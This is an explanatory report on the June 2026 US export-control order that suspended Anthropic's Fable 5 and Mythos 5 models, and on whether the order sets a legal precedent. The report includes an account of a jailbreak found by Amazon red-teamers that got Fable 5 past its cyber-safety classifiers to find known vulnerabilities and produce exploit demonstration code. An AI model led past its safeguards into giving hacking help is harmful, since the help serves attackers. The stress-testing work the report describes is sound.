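# Whether recalls of deployed AI models set a precedent for government control of commercial AI: the legal and political arguments

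## What was recalled in June 2026, and how?

In June 2026 the United States government used export-control law to restrict two commercial AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Their developer, the San Francisco company Anthropic, responded by switching both models off for all customers worldwide. The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. In *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction of the episode for Fortune magazine, Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote that Washington had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Lawyers, legislators and the companies have since argued over whether the episode gave the government a lasting power over AI products already on the market.

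### The two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the post that announced their return. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers find them. Fable 5 was the public version, which Anthropic described at its launch on 9 June as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available.

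Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model when a user appears to be asking for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set these classifiers to err on the side of refusal, so they also block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls a safety margin.

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous help, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour, which may lie inside the safety margin, where it can do little harm. Anthropic had warned at launch that it did not expect Fable 5, or any other model, to resist every jailbreak.

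Anthropic could withdraw a widely used product in one evening because customers never held a copy of either model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Anthropic sells only remote access. Users send prompts through an app or a programming interface, the model runs on servers they don't control, and they receive only the answer. A developer that had published its weights for download could not have recalled the copies.

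### From a phone call to an order

The trouble began at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Amazon researchers who were stress-testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

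On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company must fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline before it imposed the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order itself. But a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

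Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei.

The US government restricts which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country. A company that wants to export a controlled item may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system. A company can also make an export without sending anything abroad. If it reveals controlled technology to a foreign person who is in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country that person comes from. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder).

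BIS usually sets its requirements in public rules that apply to everyone. It can also send one company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, that requires a licence for a stated export. The letter takes effect at once, with no period for public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

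Lutnick's letter of 12 June (the June directive) was of this kind. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or making it available to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and a provision of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules made under it, but whether either covers remote access is legally contested. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the relevant ECRA power, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security.

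Reporters who saw the letter disagreed about whether it contained a reason. Reuters found one in Lutnick's reference to the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg's journalists wrote in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), published by News Times, that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions seem fair, because Lutnick named a danger in the regulation's terms but did not give the facts that made it likely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had so far described its evidence of the jailbreak only verbally.

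The order still allowed Americans to use the models inside the United States. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and any use by a foreign person would have put the company in breach. By 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models kept running.

For the next few days the public knew the order mainly through Anthropic's summary. Reuters saw a copy on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 18 June a group of House members wrote to Lutnick that the action concerned a single AI model but appeared to be a significant new use of export-control authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

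The decision was made quickly, and at a House hearing in July, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how much analysis lay behind it (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that BIS had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said that an is-informed letter did not need such a review.

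The letter came only a day after Jassy called Bessent, so it is hard to believe that the call had no effect, but it may not have been the only cause. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. The agency was reportedly worried about Project Glasswing. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked.

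The government's view of Fable 5 before the launch is also unclear. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested the model and approved its deployment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The two accounts contradict each other if the official meant a request made before 9 June, but not if the official meant the demands of 12 June.

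### How serious was the jailbreak?

Almost everyone who has publicly described the jailbreak had something at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a supplier to it, and the source of the report. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei declined.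 He called the order a last resort and said the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Sacks has a serious argument. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and by Sacks's account it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Fable 5 was the same model behind a set of filters. If the filters fail, the public has access to the model that Anthropic said was too dangerous to release, and in Sacks's view a bypass that makes a cyberweapon usable cannot be minor.

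Anthropic disputed that the filters had failed in any way that mattered. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such grounds, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

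On 30 June, Anthropic published a more detailed account, which said that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic also reported that it had since run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, and it named eight of them. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

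Some outsiders backed this reading. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A security researcher who had reviewed the findings said Amazon's team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

The evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers obtained, because its comparison is specific and the government has not answered it with a technical account of its own. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got from the technique, so it cannot rule out that a more determined attacker would have got more. Sacks worried about that possibility. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that its monitoring would catch and shut down attacks that got past the filters.

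The charge that Amodei refused to act is harder to settle. Neither of Anthropic's two statements addresses it. Herrera and Nolan's source said that the company argued in frantic calls that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could easily do the same. An official who had just asked for a fix or a withdrawal could reasonably take this as a refusal, and someone at Anthropic could just as reasonably think they were correcting the facts. A technical fix within hours looks unrealistic, since Anthropic did not announce its improved classifier until 30 June. Withdrawing the models was feasible, and the company did so that night.

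Semafor cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House issued the order partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, Tom's Hardware reported. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak. Others suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any link, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial less persuasive when he publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

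### The terms of the return

Talks began over the weekend and had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Ten days later, a second letter eased the restrictions for the first time. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick sent it to Anthropic's chief compute officer and credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks. He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 alone, and only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The staff exemption removed an oddity Rozenshtein had noticed, that a control on the models could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair them. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. For four days, a cabinet secretary decided by name which organisations could use a commercial AI model, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right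 to change the list "at any time".

The third letter, of 30 June, ended the restrictions. In a post on X that day, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion and announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". The letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

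Anthropic wrote in a post the same day that it had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding work. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that paraphrase is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the praise also covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick issued the order.

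The promises about the future go well beyond the jailbreak:

- Designated government partners will get early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before it publishes them.
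- The company will set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack and how easily someone could find it. No such scale existed on 12 June, so the two sides had no shared measure of severity.

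The order covered only two models, but the settlement included commitments about later ones. Nothing Anthropic announced concerned users' location or nationality, although Lutnick had framed the order in those terms. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted at the time that it remained unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

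The order stood for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Fable 5 was unavailable from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, between 18 and 19 days. Published figures for the outage range from "two weeks" (Fortune, 2026) to "about three weeks" (Sobhan, for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle). The approved US organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again after 14 days, though Anthropic first had to reconnect them. Other Glasswing partners waited longer. On 30 June, when no licence requirement remained, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on widening access to include them.

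### Why "recall" is only partly the right word

Anthropic used the word "recalling" on the first night, and commentators soon adopted it, as in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The word describes the effect well, because the government acted against a product in public use on grounds of safety and security, and within hours nobody could use it. Sacks's account strengthens the comparison, since he says the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before turning to export controls. The shutdown was therefore close to what officials had originally wanted, and cannot have surprised them.

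"Recall" is legally inexact here. The June directive required a licence for exports to other countries and for access by foreign persons anywhere, which is not formally a ban. It did not cover Americans in the United States, and CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that it did not order a general public shutdown. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company that already verified its customers' nationality and location might have kept its US service running under the same directive.

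Lutnick did not invoke any statute on the recall of dangerous products, so he did not have to show that Fable 5 met a legal definition of one. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal if that happens. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in the prospectus for its share sale that the government could take similar action again, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

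## How can a single government order become a precedent?

In court, a precedent is a ruling that later judges must or may follow. The June directive produced no such ruling, because Lutnick withdrew it first. People who call the recall a precedent often mean something looser: the government has done this once and will find it easier to do again. A single order can grow into a lasting power in five ways:

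- A court rules that the order was lawful.
- The agency adopts a new reading of its statute and keeps to it.
- The executive repeats the conduct for years and Congress accepts it.
- Congress writes the power into law.
- Companies change how they behave because they expect another order.

These work at very different speeds. Companies can adjust within weeks, while courts have mostly deferred to executive practice only after decades of it.

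### A court upholds the order

A court can uphold an order only if someone harmed by it sues, the dispute is still live when the judge reaches it, and the judge decides the legal question instead of ending the case on other grounds. The ruling's weight depends on the court. A Supreme Court ruling binds every other court in the country, and a federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts beneath it. A trial judge's ruling binds no other judge, though lawyers can still cite it.

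Judges also tend to decide no more than they have to. A ruling that BIS could restrict Mythos 5 might rest on that model's hacking abilities and leave open whether BIS could restrict a less capable model.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the June directive in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June, as Harvard Law Review noted. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Federal courts generally decline to rule on an order that has ended, although there are exceptions. Lutnick conceded nothing about the law, so a later official can claim the same authority, which no court has ruled on.

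A government can revive such a claim decades later. In 1971 President Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on many imports, which lasted less than five months. He relied at first on ordinary trade laws, and government lawyers invoked a wartime emergency statute only after importers sued. A specialised appeals court accepted their argument in 1975. Half a century later, President Trump imposed far larger tariffs under that statute's successor, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the government cited Nixon's tariffs as precedent, according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*.

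The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices held that one appellate opinion, expressly limited in scope, could not settle what the statute meant. They added that no president had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA, which was "strong evidence that it does not exist". A challenger could make a similar argument about the ECRA provision that Lutnick was apparently the first to use. That argument would be weaker, because ECRA was only eight years old in June 2026, while IEEPA was nearly fifty. Tariffs are also a form of tax, a power the Constitution reserves to Congress, whereas Congress plainly gave the executive power over exports.

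### An agency changes its reading of a statute

An agency must interpret its statute every time it applies it, and an interpretation it holds for years can shape the law without a lawsuit. The disputed interpretation here is that a company "exports" a model when it lets a foreign user run the model remotely. BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Agencies are allowed to change their minds. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009), which arose from swearing at televised awards shows. For years the Federal Communications Commission had indicated that it would not act against a broadcaster over a single passing expletive. In 2004 it announced that one expletive could break the ban on indecent broadcasts, and it later applied that view to two Fox programmes. A lower court held that the commission had not justified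 the change. The Supreme Court disagreed, and set out what an agency has to do when it reverses itself:

- It must show that it knows it is changing position. It cannot depart from an earlier policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force.
- It must give good reasons for the new policy, though it need not prove them better than the old ones.
- It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

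The commission passed the test because it had said openly that its earlier rulings were "no longer good law". It had also declined to penalise the broadcasters, so nobody could complain of being punished without warning.

If BIS wanted to turn the June directive into a settled position, it would do well to follow the same steps by stating publicly that remote access to a model now counts as an export, explaining why, and addressing the fact that American companies built worldwide services on the older view. A private letter to one company is poorly suited to that. A court may not be able to hold BIS to the *Fox* standard, however, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, on which the standard rests.

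An agency can explain well why it changed its reading of a statute and still be wrong about what the statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even when the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, giving it more weight if it is careful, well reasoned and consistent with what the agency said before and afterwards. A reading carries the most weight if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since.

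By those measures, the interpretation behind the June directive starts out weak. It came eight years after ECRA, was hard to square with what BIS had said about cloud services, and appeared in a letter sent the day after Jassy's call to the Treasury Secretary. In *Loper Bright*, the Court cited a wartime case that had dismissed an official's view because it had "hardly seasoned" into settled practice. The directive's interpretation had only eighteen days to do so.

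The government has better arguments than this suggests. Congress sometimes expressly gives an agency discretion, and a court then asks only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Government lawyers could argue that a power over emerging technologies "essential to national security" is such a grant. Agencies have also done fairly well in court since *Chevron* was overruled. Jacobi and Mickel, in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, reviewed the first seven months of lower-court decisions and found considerable support for agencies' interpretations.

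A government practice with a weak legal basis can also gain authority over time. In 1974 the Supreme Court had to decide whether people who lived in Mexico or Canada and commuted to jobs in the United States counted as returning permanent residents. The term didn't fit people who lived abroad very well, but immigration officials had long applied it to them, and Congress had looked at the practice without changing it. The Court gave that history "great weight" and upheld the practice for both daily and seasonal commuters, though four of the nine justices dissented.

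BIS could start such a history now by publishing its reading and applying it to every developer. It would not need a judge's permission, because *Loper Bright* governs how courts decide cases and does not legally bind the executive. Barczewski (2024) explains this in a Congressional Research Service report, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. BIS's reading would apply in practice until someone successfully challenged it.

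### The executive repeats itself and Congress accepts it

Courts sometimes treat a long course of government conduct as evidence that the conduct is lawful. The classic statement of this principle comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a Supreme Court case that the government lost. That April, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, so President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the government replied that earlier presidents had seized factories too.

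Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that even if other presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, this did not take away Congress's power to make the laws. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but gave past practice more weight. He wrote that courts may read the Constitution in the light of a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice, long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress", if nobody had questioned it before.

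Frankfurter's example was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). Congress had opened public land to private claims, but presidents had withdrawn parts of it 252 times over 80 years. The Court accepted that Congress had let presidents have this power. Frankfurter then examined whether the earlier seizures of industry amounted to a comparable practice.

| Earlier seizures | Why they did not help Truman |
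|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln's seizure of railways in the Civil War | Fighting had already interrupted troop movements there, and Congress ratified the order |
| Woodrow Wilson's eleven seizures in the First World War | Wilson acted, or said he acted, under statutes |
| Three of Franklin Roosevelt's twelve seizures before June 1943 | Existing law authorised them |
| Six more of Roosevelt's twelve | They came after Congress had declared war |
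| Roosevelt's remaining three, from June to December 1941 | They were comparable, but there were only three in six months |

Only three "isolated instances" remained from a long list of seizures. They were too few, too limited in scope and too brief to set a precedent, and the legal justification officials gave at the time was also inadequate. Nor had Congress accepted them. Since 1916 it had authorised seizures by statute at least 16 times, always with conditions. In 1947 it considered a general power to seize plants in national emergencies, but the House rejected the idea by more than three to one.

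Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. The June directive also lasted only a short time, but it ended because Lutnick chose to end it.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which FindLaw reprints, has had more influence on later courts. Jackson argued that a president's power rises and falls with the attitude of Congress, and he sorted cases into three groups:

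1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight", congressional inaction may in practice invite the president to act, and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
3. The president acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. He can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away.

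Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other methods and Truman had used none of them. He also examined the government's best example, Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in June 1941, and found it too different to be "even a precedent".

Three later cases show what kind of history is enough. After Iranian revolutionaries took American diplomats hostage in 1979, the United States won their release partly by suspending Americans' lawsuits against Iran and sending the claims to an international tribunal. No statute directly authorised the suspension, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) because presidents had settled claims against foreign governments since the eighteenth century and Congress had implicitly accepted the practice in laws it passed. Justice William Rehnquist stressed that the Court was deciding only the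 dispute before it, and in 2026 the justices described the decision as "exceedingly narrow".

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had ordered state courts to obey an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners, and the government defended the order by citing the same history of settling claims. The Court rejected that argument, saying that no president had ever given state courts such an order.

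Presidents may fill vacant posts without the Senate's consent while it is in recess. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court accepted that this power covers breaks in the middle of a session, because presidents had often made appointments in such breaks and the Senate had long tolerated them. But the Court struck down President Barack Obama's appointments to a labour board because he had made them during a three-day break, and past practice supported appointments only in longer breaks.

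### Applying the test to the June directive

The government would first argue that it does not need this history. Lutnick invoked a statute, which would put him in the strongest position under Jackson's scheme. The history matters if a court decides that ECRA is unclear about remote access or does not cover it.

The directive fails Frankfurter's test at every point. It was a single order that lasted 18 days, not a systematic or unbroken practice. Congress knew about it, but House members questioned it in writing within six days, and a lawsuit followed five days later. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the administration also held back a new OpenAI model that month and lifted the restriction at the end of June. Even if a court counted that as a second instance, two cases in one month are weaker support than the three that failed to help Truman.

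A good government lawyer would describe the practice broadly, as BIS telling companies by letter that they need a licence. BIS has sent these "is-informed" letters for years, and Congress appears to have accepted its rule on deemed exports, according to Harvard Law Review. On that description the June directive looks like routine administration, but on a narrower one, BIS cutting off remote access to a commercial AI model, it was unprecedented. Much would depend on which description a judge accepted. *Dames & Moore* and *Medellín* drew on the same history of settling claims, and the government lost *Medellín* because the Court described the president's action more narrowly. The narrower description seems better here too, because the objection to the June directive is about remote access, and nobody disputes that BIS may send letters.

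Congress's attitude is also hard to read. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that its members thought existing law fell short. A challenger would compare this with Congress's choice to withhold a power in 1947, but the comparison is imperfect because a vote in one chamber is not a decision by Congress as a whole.

No court has said how many repetitions are enough, but the cases suggest that BIS would have to issue similar orders against several developers, under more than one president and over many years, and publish the same legal justification each time. Most importantly, Congress would have to know about the orders and go along with them. Its silence would strengthen the precedent a little. Passing laws that assumed the power existed, as Congress did with foreign claims, or renewing the export-control statute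 without objecting would strengthen it much more. Half a dozen orders from one administration, with lawsuits pending and congressional committees objecting, would probably not be enough.

### Congress writes the power into law

A statute would settle most of the argument about authority, though a court could still find that it violated the Constitution. Passing one requires a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Congress can also approve a president's action after the fact, as it did in 1863 when it ratified Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a judge review his detention. Justice William Douglas cited this in *Youngstown* as an example of a presidential action whose legality the courts might never have settled.

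Legislators rarely grant such a power without conditions. Frankfurter found that the seizure laws typically limited how long the government could hold a plant, named the emergencies that justified a seizure or required officials to try negotiation first. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that tariff laws cap rates, set time limits and require investigations before the president can act. If Congress does the same for AI models, the power it grants will probably be narrower than the one Lutnick claimed, but much harder to challenge.

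Asking Congress for authority carries some risk for the government. If Congress debates a proposal and clearly rejects it, the rejection can be used as evidence against the executive, as it was in Truman's steel seizure case. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on AI models, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in July that a major AI law was unlikely to pass in 2026.

### Companies expect it to happen again

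A developer can fear a government order even if it thinks the order is unlawful. Anthropic lost its newest product worldwide in one evening, and a favourable ruling months later would not have restored the weeks of sales it lost. Any competitor can see that it faces the same risk, and the easiest protection is to show officials a model before release and wait until they seem satisfied. If every developer does this, the result is de facto licensing, in which companies need government approval to release a model although no law requires it.

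A single order can influence companies' later decisions if the government credibly threatens to issue another, as Lutnick did when he kept the right to reimpose the controls. Courts have little chance to intervene, because a company that delays a launch after a phone call has no order to challenge. Such informal pressure is also weak evidence of executive practice, because a court would look for acts that Congress knew about, and Congress rarely knows about private conversations.

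Fear may also make companies less open with the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins use "precedent" in this sense when they imagine a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. If no law requires the company to report them, and reporting could lead to an improvised crackdown, its executives might hesitate. The worry is plausible, since the June directive came a day after Jassy's report to officials. But it is still a prediction, and developers who want government contracts or early warning of official concerns have reasons to keep talking to officials.

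### Could the reversal discourage another order?

The events of June could also discourage officials from issuing a second letter. The administration dropped the controls in under three weeks, amid objections from security experts and legislators, and Kessler still had to defend them in Congress afterwards. Rozenshtein observed within days that the government wanted a quick end because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials also know that opponents have now had time to prepare a lawsuit.

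The lack of a ruling on the June directive also supports this view. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), on the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, Jackson warned in dissent that a court's approval can do more lasting harm than the order itself. He argued that an order tends to end with the emergency, while a ruling that justifies it remains available to any later official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

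But officials also got a quick shutdown and Anthropic's promises about future models. The government never had to defend its legal theory to a judgment, and it has some reason to avoid doing so. Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general, remarked in *Youngstown* that prudent administrations stop short of "provoking a judicial test" of their vaguest claims. He was writing about powers with no basis in statute, but the incentive is similar when the government relies on a doubtful reading of a statute, because a defeat in court would remove its threat against every developer at once.

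The reversal therefore seems more likely to change how officials try to control commercial AI than to stop them from trying. They may well avoid suddenly and publicly cutting off another product with millions of users. Privately asking a company to delay its next release would be less risky for them and would leave no order for a court to review.

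## Did export-control law authorise the order?

Lutnick had a good legal basis for stopping Anthropic from sending the models' weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff. But customers never received the weights. The models went off the market because the directive also covered people who only used them over the internet, and the government's case for that is much weaker. It depends on an unusual reading of the word "export" and a strained reading of both provisions that Lutnick cited.

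One of those provisions is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, a part of ECRA that directs the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which BIS wrote to keep American products away from certain foreign military-intelligence services. The government needs only one of them to authorise the order. But both apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so they cover remote use of a model only if that use counts as one of the three.

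### The power over emerging technologies

Subsection (a) of section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the president to run a regular process in which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with other agencies as appropriate, identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how export controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread abroad. The process must include a period for public notice and comment. Subsection (b) gives the Secretary of Commerce a power over "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

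The government's best argument comes from the same sentence, which allows the Secretary to use interim controls, for example by "informing a person that a license is required". That phrase nearly describes the June directive. Congress presumably provided for interim controls because some dangers require quick action, which would be hard if the Secretary had to consult the public first.

That is a fair point about purpose, but the wording favours the critics. The sentence ties both interim and permanent controls to technology that agencies have already identified. Interim letters would still be useful on this reading, because BIS may need months to write detailed regulations after a technology is identified, and a letter can impose controls in the meantime. Some export lawyers understood the Act this way from the start. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*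 (2018), a law firm's guide from the month after the Act was enacted, described the Act as effectively requiring BIS to lead an interagency process to identify these technologies.

Nobody appears to have followed that process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The models had been out for three days, the public had no chance to comment, and Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. The government could try to rely on an earlier identification of a wider category. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explained that in January 2025 BIS introduced controls on the weights of closed models, meaning models with unpublished weights, and invited comments until mid-May. But these controls were part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration disowned that May as a burden on innovation. The model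 controls also covered only weights. The Office of Rep. Liccardo and three other House members asked Lutnick in their letter of 18 June whether he had followed the statutory process and, if not, what authority he had to bypass it.

The omission also meant that officials could act by private letter without weighing evidence about foreign technology. Section 4817 requires agencies to weigh such evidence before Commerce imposes a control, and Anthropic's argument was of this kind: it said that rival models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

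### The power over military intelligence

The government has a stronger argument under the military-intelligence rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military-intelligence service of a listed country. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a group that includes Iran and North Korea. The product does not have to be on the government's control list, and the rule does not require an interagency process first.

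Lawyers at Mayer Brown think the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. Lutnick's later statements also suggest that this rule was the main ground for the order. His letter of 26 June, which Axios described, and his announcement of 30 June, which Fox Business quoted, both referred to "diversion risks", which is the rule's vocabulary.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is less useful here. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a regulator can ask what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Section 744.22 does not require BIS to ask what the model adds, so BIS could find the risk of Russian military intelligence obtaining a product unacceptable even if a similar one is on sale elsewhere.

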